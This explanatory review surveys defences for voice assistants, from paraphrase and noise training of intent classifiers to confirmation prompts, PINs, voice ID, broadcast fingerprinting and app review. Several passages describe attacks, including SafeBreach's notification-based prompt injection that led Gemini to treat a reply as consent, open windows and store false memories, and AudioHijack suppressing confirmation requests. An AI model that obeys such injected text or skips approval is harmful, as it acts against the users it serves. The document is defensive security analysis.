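| Adversarial training | Word error rate under the best earlier attack cut from 99.5% to 30–39% | 67% to 71% under the feature-vocoder attack | Mainly much longer training |
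| Noise-augmented training | Attack success cut from 88% to 74% on one model | Still 100% on two of four models | Between 1.4 points fewer and 0.8 points more word errors |
| Randomized smoothing | Planting a sentence required about 80 times the energy | About a third of words wrong under a quiet untargeted attack | Word error rate up from 8% to 14% with the stronger noise, and 16 transcriptions |

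## What makes an intent classifier resist changed wording and misheard words?

The easiest remedy is to train the classifier on paraphrases and on transcripts with simulated recognition errors. Both usually help, but in the main study of paraphrases, even the best-trained classifier misclassified most of the hard ones. Some methods can guarantee that a classifier's output won't change, but only when words are replaced with synonyms from a fixed list, and people rephrase requests in many other ways.

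### Training on paraphrases

In *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019), Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues at Facebook tested a classifier for requests about alarms and the weather, with 11 intents and 7 kinds of slot. To find paraphrases that confused it, they translated the test requests into Czech or Spanish and back. "Put all alarms on pause" came back from Czech as "put all alarms on a break". They made more variants with a network that encodes a sentence, adds noise to the encoding and decodes the result into words.

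The researchers sampled only from variants that changed the predicted intent. Two people relabelled each sampled variant, a third settled disagreements, and they removed sentences that were meaningless or ambiguous. The new labels were necessary because a changed prediction can be correct, as with "cancel" and "pause".

A request counted as correct only if the classifier got the intent and every slot right. Accuracy was 87.1% on the normal test set and averaged 29.2% on the four sets of variants. The researchers kept only variants that changed the predicted intent, so the second figure doesn't measure how often paraphrases fail. On LAUG's paraphrases, which weren't selected for difficulty, BERT lost only about 5 points.

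The first remedy was to also translate the training requests into another language and back, and add the results to the training data. Each paraphrase kept the intent label of its original. Slots were harder to label because translation moves or rewrites them. The original classifier labelled them, so its mistakes entered the training data.

The second remedy, logit pairing, adds a penalty when a request and its paraphrase get different scores. (Logits are the raw scores a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities.) The loss becomes

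ordinary loss + (λ / P) · Σ (over P pairs) [ L(I, I′) + Σ (over slots s) L(Sₛ, S′ₛ) ].

I and I′ are the intent scores for the request and its paraphrase, Sₛ and S′ₛ are the scores for a slot, and L is the mean squared difference between two sets of scores. The weight λ was 0.01. Suppose "pause my current alarm" scores 4 for "pause" and 1 for "cancel", while "suspend my current alarm" scores 1.5 and 2.5. Then L is (2.5² + 1.5²) / 2 = 4.25, and training brings the two sets of scores closer together.

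The table leaves out a second Czech set, made with another translation system, but the average includes it.

| Training | Normal requests | Czech | Spanish | Noisy network | Average of four sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 87.1% | 34.2% | 21.4% | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| Five ordinary models combined | 88.2% | 34.0% | 23.7% | 35.4% | 31.2% |
| Spanish paraphrases | 86.8% | 41.4% | 41.5% | 37.5% | 39.1% |
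| Czech and Spanish paraphrases | 86.4% | 47.4% | 40.8% | 36.0% | 40.3% |
| Pairing with Spanish paraphrases | 84.7% | 35.5% | 45.3% | 31.7% | 37.2% |
| Both remedies, both languages | 83.6% | 48.5% | 42.5% | 32.6% | 41.3% |

Training on Spanish paraphrases also helped the classifier with Czech paraphrases and the noisy network's sentences, so it learned something more general than the patterns of one translator. Pairing did not help with the noisy network's sentences.

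The comparison slightly favours the remedies because the test sentences were the ones that had fooled the ordinary model, and almost any other model would do a little better on them. Combining five ordinary models raised the average by 2 points, a rough estimate of this advantage, while the best mix raised it by 12.

#### Is the trade worth it?

Compared with ordinary training, the best mix gets 121 more of every 1,000 hard paraphrases right and 35 more of every 1,000 normal requests wrong. If a share q of all requests is as hard as the test paraphrases, the mix breaks even when

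12.1 · q = 3.5 · (1 − q),

which gives q ≈ 22%. Training on both languages without pairing gains 11.1 points and costs only 0.7, so it breaks even at about 6%. Adding pairing to that gains one more point on hard paraphrases and costs another 2.8 on normal requests. It pays only if hard paraphrases make up about three quarters of all requests, which is implausible for any real assistant. A developer should probably use the paraphrases and skip the pairing.

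Einolghozati and colleagues suspect that pairing stops the classifier from using weak clues that usually point to the right intent. Neither remedy offers much protection against a deliberate attacker, since the retrained models still misclassified about 59% of the hard paraphrases. The researchers also didn't search for new paraphrases that fool the retrained models, as an adaptive attacker would.

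Work on larger models has also used the idea behind pairing. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a language model to respond to a prompt wrapped in manipulative text as it would to the plain prompt. Mousavi and colleagues did something similar for disturbed audio with AnchorPrompt, even where the model's original answer was wrong. A classifier that mistakes "play music" for a music query could become perfectly consistent this way and still make the same mistake on every paraphrase.

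A related method adds noise to the numbers that represent each word during training. Senay, Youbi Idrissi and Haziza (2020) used it in *VirAAL* to train an intent classifier with far fewer labelled examples. On SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests, the classifier reached 97.9% intent accuracy with labels for a tenth of the data, compared with 96.9% for ordinary training on all the labels. Half of the labels it used were for requests it had been unsure about. But they describe the aim of such training as better generalisation rather than defence, and they didn't test it against attacks.

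### Training on simulated mishearings

Speech noise injection prepares a classifier for recognition errors. A program adds errors that a speech recogniser might make to written training sentences, and the classifier learns to identify the correct intent despite them. Developers usually build this program by running recordings through one recogniser and training a language model to imitate its mistakes.

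Recognisers make different mistakes, though, as Jung, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interventional Speech Noise Injection for ASR Generalizable Spoken Language Understanding*. Suppose one recogniser gets "cue" wrong 40% of the time and never gets "read" wrong. A program that imitates its errors will often change "cue" but never change "read". If the assistant later switches to a recogniser that writes "lead" for "read", the classifier won't have been trained on that error.

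In the imitating program, the probability that a word x becomes t in the damaged text is

P(t | x) = Σ (over z) P(t | x, z) · P(z | x),

where z is 1 if the program damages the word and 0 if it doesn't. The last factor carries the bias, because it depends on which words this recogniser found hard. Jung and colleagues replace it with a constant:

P(t | do(x)) = Σ (over z) P(t | x, z) · P(z).

The "do" notation comes from causal inference and means that the program now picks the words to damage at random. Each word has the same probability of being damaged, 15% or 21% depending on the test, so "read" is as likely to be damaged as "cue".

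The replacement also has to be an error that some recogniser might make. The program therefore multiplies its usual probability for each candidate by a second one that favours similar pronunciations, so "queue" is more likely than "sue" to replace "cue".

Jung and colleagues trained the program on errors made by DeepSpeech and tested classifiers on transcripts from a different recogniser. In the QNLI task, a classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question; in RTE, whether one sentence follows from another; and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive. The table shows accuracy with heavy background noise before the slash and with no background noise after it.

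| Training text | QNLI | RTE | SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undamaged | 70.2% / 90.0% | 45.8% / 78.6% | 79.1% / 93.5% |
| Errors copied from DeepSpeech | 71.0% / 86.0% | 46.4% / 60.7% | 80.9% / 92.9% |
| Errors spread over all words | 76.9% / 86.0% | 56.6% / 60.7% | 82.4% / 91.6% |
| Errors copied from the test recogniser | 74.0% / 88.7% | 53.6% / 60.7% | 84.0% / 92.9% |

In heavy noise, errors copied from a recogniser other than the one used in the test hardly helped. The corrected method scored 3 to 11 points higher than undamaged text, and on two of the three tasks it also beat errors copied from the test recogniser. The 56.6% on RTE is not much better than guessing, because that task has only two possible answers.

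On RTE, training on damaged text lowered accuracy without noise by 18 points. In light noise, the corrected method helped on two tasks and made almost no difference on RTE. A developer whose recogniser rarely makes mistakes could easily lose more accuracy than they gain, and would do better to damage fewer words in training.

None of these tasks is intent classification, but the closest is deciding whether a customer's turn in a conversation calls for outside information. On that task, the F1 score was 89.9 with copied errors and only slightly higher, 90.5, with the corrected method. The gain was larger when the system had to find the right piece of information, where its first choice was correct in 66% of cases instead of 57%. This fits the LAUG results, where altered slot values probably caused most of the performance loss. A classifier can often guess the intent from the remaining words,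 but a search for a misspelled hotel name goes wrong.

The program also corrupts one token at a time, so it rarely reproduces the errors of a recogniser that garbles a whole phrase. Training cannot help when the error leaves a plausible request, such as a reminder for five when the user said nine.

### Teaching the classifier which words matter

A classifier that has learned to associate the word "alarm" with setting alarms may misread a request to check one. Chen and colleagues misled a trained classifier with a few coding words, an extreme case of this reliance on particular words. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) aims to correct the problem by specifying during training which words should decide the answer.

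The advice comes partly from a larger language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which receives the request and the full list of intents. The method hides random words and records how the model's probability for the right intent changes. It then fits a weight for every word by solving

minimise Σ (over trials i) (zᵢ − α · mᵢ)² + λ‖α‖².

Here zᵢ is a score that rises with the probability in trial i, mᵢ is a list of ones and zeros marking which words were visible, and α holds the weights. The model is given all the intents, so in a request to check an alarm, "check" should get a high weight because "alarm" fits several intents. The method combines these weights with two older estimates of word importance. While the small classifier, RoBERTa, learns the intents, a second loss term penalises it for relying on words other than the important ones.

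For the attack, GPT-4o rewrote test requests by adding keywords from an easily confused intent or by replacing the original keywords with them. The three datasets were HWU64 (64 everyday intents), Banking77 (77 banking intents) and Clinc150 (150 intents from ten areas).

| Dataset and training data | Normal requests, before → after | Attacked requests, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HWU64, 5 examples per intent | 75.6% → 79.1% | 62.4% → 70.6% |
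| Banking77, 5 examples per intent | 74.0% → 78.6% | 53.8% → 58.1% |
| Clinc150, 5 examples per intent | 88.0% → 89.7% | 71.7% → 74.7% |
| Banking77, all examples | 92.6% → 93.5% | 70.3% → 85.0% |

Unlike pairing, this method also improved the classifier on normal requests. The gain of almost 15 points in the last row is the most impressive, but the researchers chose the attack keywords with their own word-weighting method. The test therefore targets exactly the words the defence had learned to handle, and a different attack might do more damage. Some swaps may also change the correct intent, as when "set" replaces "check" in a request about an alarm.

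### Guarantees for listed synonyms

All the results so far depend on which altered sentences the researchers happened to try. Certified robustness replaces the trial with a proof. *SAFER* (2020) defines it for text by giving every word a set of permitted substitutes. A classifier f is certified on a request x with correct intent y if

f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ that the substitutes allow.

Longer texts have too many permitted versions to check each one separately. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues report a median of 10³¹ permitted versions for film reviews in one common collection. They instead used interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take.

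A toy classifier shows the principle. It adds up one number per word and answers "cancel alarm" if the total is above zero.

| Word in the request | Permitted words and their numbers | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cancel | cancel 2.0, drop 1.2, scrap 0.9 | 0.9 |
| the | the 0 | 0 |
| alarm | alarm 0.5, buzzer −0.3 | −0.3 |

The lowest possible total is 0.6, so a single addition proves that none of the six versions can change the answer. In a real network, each layer passes its ranges to the next, and the ranges grow wider than the values that can occur. A classifier may therefore be robust to every swap and still fail certification. Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by including the worst-case bound in the training loss.

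Their models classified 75% of film reviews correctly against a search for the most damaging word swaps, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after training on random swaps. On pairs of short sentences, the figures were 75%, 41% and 71%. Requests to an assistant are also short, so training on random swaps might provide most of the same robustness, though without a guarantee. None of the certification studies described here tested intent classifiers.

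The newest of them, *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), limits how steeply the output can change and how quickly that slope can change. On a task with ten question topics, one of its models withstood attacks on 89% to 91% of the questions it had classified correctly before the attack. But those were only 63.3% of all questions, compared with 72.6% for the same kind of model without the defence. Under the strongest attack, the defended model therefore classified about 56% of all questions correctly.

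A certificate's usefulness also depends on its list of word substitutions. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) fills the list with the nearest words in a table of word vectors, as several others do. If "pause" is close enough to "cancel", the method will train the classifier to ignore a difference that matters to the user. Bouri and colleagues add that many methods assume, often unrealistically, that the defender knows the attacker's list.

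Most real changes of wording aren't on any such list. These guarantees cover only swaps that keep every word in its place, but "I won't need the alarm after all" differs from "cancel the alarm" in both the number and order of words. Bouri and colleagues leave even deleted words to future work. The synonym lists also miss mishearings, because a recogniser confuses words that sound alike, whatever they mean. A developer could list sound-alikes instead, much as *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) verified classifiers against changed letters as well as synonyms. That would cover "luck" and "lock" but not "outdoors" and "out doors", where the number of words changes.

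### Rejecting requests that match no intent

Sometimes a request matches none of the listed intents. The simplest way to reject it is to set a minimum for the highest probability, but, as in speech recognition, the probabilities only compare the candidates with each other. Suppose a question about ice cream gets raw scores of 2 for "check balance", −1 for "list spending" and −2 for "pay bill". The usual conversion to probabilities gives "check balance" 94%, although a real question about the balance might have a raw score of 8. Senay and colleagues note that neural networks often give high probabilities to inputs far from anything in their training data.

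A developer can also train a "none of these" intent. The Facebook data had two such intents, for unsupported requests about alarms or the weather. This works best when the developer can foresee which unsupported requests will resemble supported ones. Bispham (2020) argues in a doctoral thesis, *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*, that there is too much possible irrelevant input for any training set to cover in enough detail.

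Bispham therefore proposes separate checks before the assistant acts, including one that uses translation. The English word "current" can describe a bank balance or a river, but German uses different words for the two. An assistant could translate each request, classify it in both languages, and refuse to act if the intents differ.

There was no multilingual assistant to test this on, so Bispham counted shared words instead. "I kept my balance in the current" had misled a banking classifier and shares two words with the genuine request for the current balance. In Google's German translations, the two sentences share none. Across nine such sentences, the total number of shared words fell from 21 to 12, but two of the sentences still shared just as many as before.

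This evidence is thin. Bispham left out sentences that Google mistranslated, but a mistranslation of an honest request would make the assistant refuse it. The test included no honest requests, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate. An attacker who knew about the check could also look for sentences that mislead the classifier in both languages. A single multilingual model handling both versions might make the same mistake twice.

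The other check looks for nonsense syllables that speech recognition turns into a command. FlexSR, a pronunciation tutor based on research into how people recognise words, compares a sound with the word the speaker was supposed to say. It rejected about five-sixths of 42 nonsense words, but also 7 of 14 real words spoken by a person. It reported an inserted speech sound in seven of the nonsense words and none of the real ones. A filter based on that error alone would have accepted all 14 real words but missed most of the nonsense words.

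The real words came from a live speaker and the nonsense from a speech synthesiser, so FlexSR may have reacted partly to the synthetic voice. To separate the effect of the voice from that of the words, the same person would have to speak both lists.

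## What protects the user when the models are fooled?

Some misread requests will always get through, so assistants also have checks that still work when a model misinterprets the input. For example, they may require confirmation or a PIN before acting. Each check stops only some attackers, and most checks make the assistant less convenient.

### Asking before acting

Suppose a song makes speech recognition output "unlock the front door". The intent classifier correctly treats this text as a request to unlock the door. Before running the action, ordinary software can still check it against a list of actions that need approval. This works no matter how wrong the transcript is, because the software checks only the action.

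Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for developers of voice apps, recommends asking an explicit yes-or-no question when the system's confidence is low, when it can't undo the action, or when a business rule requires it, as for payments. The confidence rule helps with ordinary errors but is weak against attacks, because an attacker can search for inputs that the model misreads with high confidence. The rule about actions that can't be undone doesn't have this weakness, because it applies regardless of the model's confidence.

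A spoken question also makes a hidden attack audible, because people who notice nothing odd in a song will still hear the assistant ask whether to unlock the door. If nobody is home, though, the attacker's recording can include the answer "yes".

The protection a confirmation question gives also depends on which part of the system produces it. In the AudioHijack tests, Voxtral-Mini often requested confirmation before sending an email, which lowered the attack's success rate. But that request was part of the model's output, and an attacker who controls the output may be able to suppress it. When a third-party Alexa app adds a product to the customer's cart, the app hands control to Alexa, which presents the details and requests confirmation, according to Amazon. A dishonest app therefore can't reword the question. Amazon's *How to Book Rides with Alexa+* describes a step in which the user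 confirms or edits the booking before the ride service charges their default card. This step offers much more protection if ordinary software blocks the booking until the user answers than if Amazon relies on the language model to request confirmation.

Every confirmation question takes time. Amazon warns developers that confirming every slot doubles the number of questions, and advises them to confirm only where a mistake would be inconvenient, such as when sending a message or booking a flight. For a household that makes 30 requests a day, confirming all of them would add about 11,000 questions a year, while confirming one in a thousand would add 11. Someone who has approved thousands of harmless requests will probably start saying "yes" before the question ends, so asking less often may protect them better.

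### Spoken PINs

An attacker who fools the models may still not know the user's PIN. Amazon's *Add PIN Confirmation to Alexa Skills* and *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles*, both updated in July 2026, set out the rules for third-party apps and cars. The smart lock maker Schlage describes how its locks work with Alexa. For shopping, Amazon offers an optional voice code, described in *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*.

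| Action | Check | Can the user do without it? | After wrong PINs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive request to a third-party app | Profile PIN and voice recognition | Yes, unless the developer makes it mandatory | Alexa locks the PIN check after too many failures |
| Unlocking a car, Alexa's own check | Profile PIN or one-time password, both with voice ID | Only by using the carmaker's PIN instead | As above for the profile PIN |
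| Unlocking a car, carmaker's check | PIN of at least four digits | The carmaker may offer an opt-out | The user has to reset the PIN after three in a row |
| Unlocking a Schlage door lock | Four-digit PIN, spoken every time | No | Alexa turns off voice unlocking after three |
| Buying something | Four-digit code | Yes, it is off unless the user sets it | – |

An attacker who gets three guesses at a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success. The real chance is higher because many people choose birthdays or simple patterns. Even so, a PIN stops most attackers who only control the sound in a room, including one who plays plain synthetic speech while everyone is out. It should also stop AudioHijack from unlocking a door if software outside the language model checks the PIN.

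But people have to say the PIN aloud. A guest can overhear it, a nearby phone can record it, and a dishonest app can ask for it. The one-time password for cars is safer in this respect, since an old recording of it is useless.

Optional PIN confirmation also leaves many users unprotected. If a user hasn't turned it on for an app, Amazon's sample code carries out the request without a PIN. This is reasonable for a pizza order, but a developer who copies the sample for a banking app should make the PIN mandatory.

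### Recognising the owner's voice

An assistant can also check who is speaking. Alexa compares a request with the voice IDs that household members have set up. Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* explains how to limit orders to recognised voices. The limit doesn't apply to Kindle books, Audible, Prime Video, third-party Alexa apps or Amazon Pay transactions. A household that wants no spoken orders can switch off voice purchasing.

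Checking for the owner's voice should stop an advert, a visitor or a stranger's synthetic voice from placing an order. It does much less against an attacker who alters the owner's speech, because the voice is still genuine. It also doesn't help when the owner asks for a summary of an email or recording that contains planted instructions, because the request did come from the owner.

The voice check is itself a trained model, so adversarial examples can mislead it too. Sun and colleagues misled six open speaker-recognition models this way but didn't test Alexa's voice ID, so its resistance to such an attack is unclear. Replaying a recording of the owner is a simpler attack. Amazon's highest confidence level for a speaker's identity requires both a voice match and a profile PIN, but a good recording of the owner saying the PIN contains both.

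### Moving approval to a screen

A company can stop an attacker with a loudspeaker from completing an action by requiring approval on a phone, because sound alone can't tap a button. Amazon's voice unlocking for doors is off by default, and the owner has to enable it in the Alexa app, according to the company's developer documentation of September 2026. A hidden command can't unlock the door in a home where nobody has done so. Once the feature is on, protection depends on the PIN rather than on approval in the app.

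Gemini seems to have used a stricter rule. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, an undated thread on Google's forum, a user complained that Gemini on a watch refused to open a garage door by voice and directed them to the Google Home app instead. The user had been opening the garage by voice while riding a bike. Another user asked Google to add spoken PINs, calling them a must-have. Google may have changed the rule since, but the complaints show why a company would be tempted to relax it.

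Alexa+ is less strict about ticket purchases. Users can review the details on a screen if their device has one, as Amazon's *About Ticketing with Alexa+* describes, but they can also book by voice alone. A spoken summary of date, venue, seats and price is easy to mishear, and people tend to listen less carefully after hearing the right event name.

The Google Home app can also notify people when a door locks or unlocks, and users can choose who receives these alerts. An alert may reveal an attack, but only after the door has been unlocked.

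### Approving something else

A confirmation protects people only if they hear and understand what they are approving. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026) showed that text in phone notifications could lead Gemini to treat a user's reply as consent to something else. Because the user did answer a question, a record of the conversation could appear to show approval. In SafeBreach's demonstrations, the attack opened smart windows, started a video stream and stored false information in Gemini's long-term memory.

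The security company reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that it had mitigated the problem by improving its content classifier. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* adds that Google made the change on its servers and that the researchers found no evidence of real attacks.

SafeBreach had earlier attacked Gemini through calendar invitations, and the new attack got past the defences Google then added. The latest fix is again a model that judges content, so another successful attack is quite possible. SafeBreach argues that such measures will remain insufficient as long as one language model receives the system's instructions and the conversation together. It also recommends tracking every channel through which the assistant communicates with the user.

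Ordinary software could protect users better by asking a fixed question that names the action, such as "Open the bedroom window?", and accepting only a reply to that question. Requiring a PIN would also help. People readily say "yes" in conversation, but a sudden request for a PIN gives them a reason to wonder what it is for. Drivers are harder to protect because they can't safely check a screen, and they are among the people most likely to have their messages read aloud.

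### Blocking known broadcasts

After the Burger King advert in 2017, Google stopped its speakers from responding to that clip. Amazon built a more general system, which VentureBeat described before the 2019 Super Bowl, when Amazon was due to air an Alexa advert.

The system turns audio into an acoustic fingerprint, a string of bits that stays much the same when a television plays the sound in a noisy room. It divides the sound into short slices of time and bands of pitch, measures the energy in each, and reduces every two-by-two block to one bit. In the 2002 method by Jaap Haitsma and Ton Kalker that Amazon cites as a model, the bit is 1 if

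(a − b) − (c − d) > 0,

where a and b are the energies of two neighbouring bands in one slice, and c and d are the energies of the same bands in the slice before. With values of 7, 4, 6 and 5, the result is 2, so the bit is 1. Amazon uses logarithms of the energies. Turning down the volume subtracts the same amount from all four, which leaves the bit unchanged. Two clips match if only a small share of their bits differ.

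Alexa's servers compare each request with fingerprints of known adverts, and with some of the other requests arriving at about the same time. If audio from at least two other customers matches, the system treats the sound as a possible broadcast and examines it more closely. Most Echo devices also store a few fingerprints of current adverts, so they can ignore those adverts without contacting the cloud.

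Amazon said its system can prevent 80% to 90% of devices from responding to broadcasts the company doesn't know about in advance (Fortune, 2018). At that rate, a broadcast that would otherwise trigger a million speakers would still trigger 100,000 to 200,000.

The method doesn't depend on recognizing words, so it should also block a hidden command in a song if many homes hear the song at once. A song played in only one home would still get through. Amazon's figure is for mentions of Alexa's name, not for adversarial songs.

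In 2019, Amazon Science's *Audio watermarking algorithm is first to solve "second-screen problem" in real time* proposed adding an inaudible pattern to a broadcast. In Amazon's experiments, a detector found the pattern almost every time in about two seconds of marked audio, even when the loudspeaker was more than 20 feet from the microphone. The detector's workload stays constant, whereas fingerprinting takes more computation as its database grows. Watermarking could keep Amazon's own adverts from waking Alexa, but it offers no protection against a malicious broadcast, because an attacker won't add the watermark.

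### Limiting queries

Attacks that learn from a cloud service's transcripts need many attempts, so a provider could limit how many recordings each customer may send. Suppose the limit is 1,000 a day. ALIF needs about 350 queries for a phrase and would finish on the first day. A targeted PhantomSound attack needs about 1,500 and would finish on the second. OCCAM needs 30,000 and would take a month. An attacker with several accounts would be faster. A much lower limit would also exclude honest customers, such as call centres that transcribe thousands of conversations.

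Returning less information may help too. A provider could withhold the confidence scores that Devil's Whisper relied on, though ALIF works without them. A provider could also look for long runs of nearly identical recordings from one account, which honest customers have little reason to send.

Neither measure affects an attacker who prepares the sound on open models. The songs that worked on both Siri and Alexa in 2024 required no queries to either company's service.

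### Reviewing third-party apps

App review is supposed to stop dishonest developers, including those who register squatting apps, before their apps reach users, but it often failed on the old platforms.

In 2019 the German company Security Research Labs (SRLabs) built apps that posed as horoscopes and random-number generators. Its *Smart Spies* (2019) describes how the apps passed review by Amazon and Google. The researchers then changed the apps' behaviour, which didn't trigger a second review. The altered apps could appear to have stopped while still listening, or ask for the user's password under the pretext of a security update. Naked Security's *Alexa and Google Home phishing apps demonstrated by researchers* (2019) reported that Amazon and Google blocked the eight apps. The attacks were still possible when SRLabs tested again that December.

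Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (not the group that built ALIF) measured the problem on a larger scale in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020). Between April 2019 and July 2020, they submitted apps that deliberately broke the platforms' rules on content or privacy. One travel app asked for the user's passport number.

| | Submitted | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alexa, general apps | 115 | 115 (100%) |
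| Alexa, children's apps | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general apps | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, children's apps | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon approved 193 of the 234 Alexa apps on the first submission. Of the other 41, 38 passed on the second submission and three after further attempts. The researchers had moved the forbidden content to later sessions, and reviewers usually tried fewer than three responses. The same method did not win approval for the 233 apps that Google rejected.

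Amazon approved some rule-breaking apps that used no tricks to get through review. It twice rejected an app that promoted hate speech, then accepted it with the same content. The researchers also submitted 20 apps from a single account within ten minutes, each breaking a different rule, and Amazon approved all of them that day. Reviewers also relied heavily on a form in which developers declared whether their app collected personal data.

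Reviewers could talk to an app but could not inspect its code, which ran on the developer's server. App names are easier to check because the platform has to know them. Google required every app's name to sound different from all others, while Amazon allowed duplicates.

When Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested 755 children's apps in Amazon's store, 31 broke the rules, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that most apps in the store were harmful. Voicebot's *Researchers Snuck 234 Policy-Flouting Alexa Skills Past Amazon* points out that Amazon also checks apps after publication, and that few people may ever enable a bad one. But users can only report an app after noticing something wrong, which is less likely when the app listens quietly.

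Amazon told the researchers in 2020 that it had added further checks. The study can't show how well certification of Alexa+ add-ons works in 2026. But if an add-on's functions still run on the developer's server, a single review before launch still has the same weakness. Amazon would have to keep testing add-ons after launch, preferably from accounts that developers can't recognise as Amazon's.
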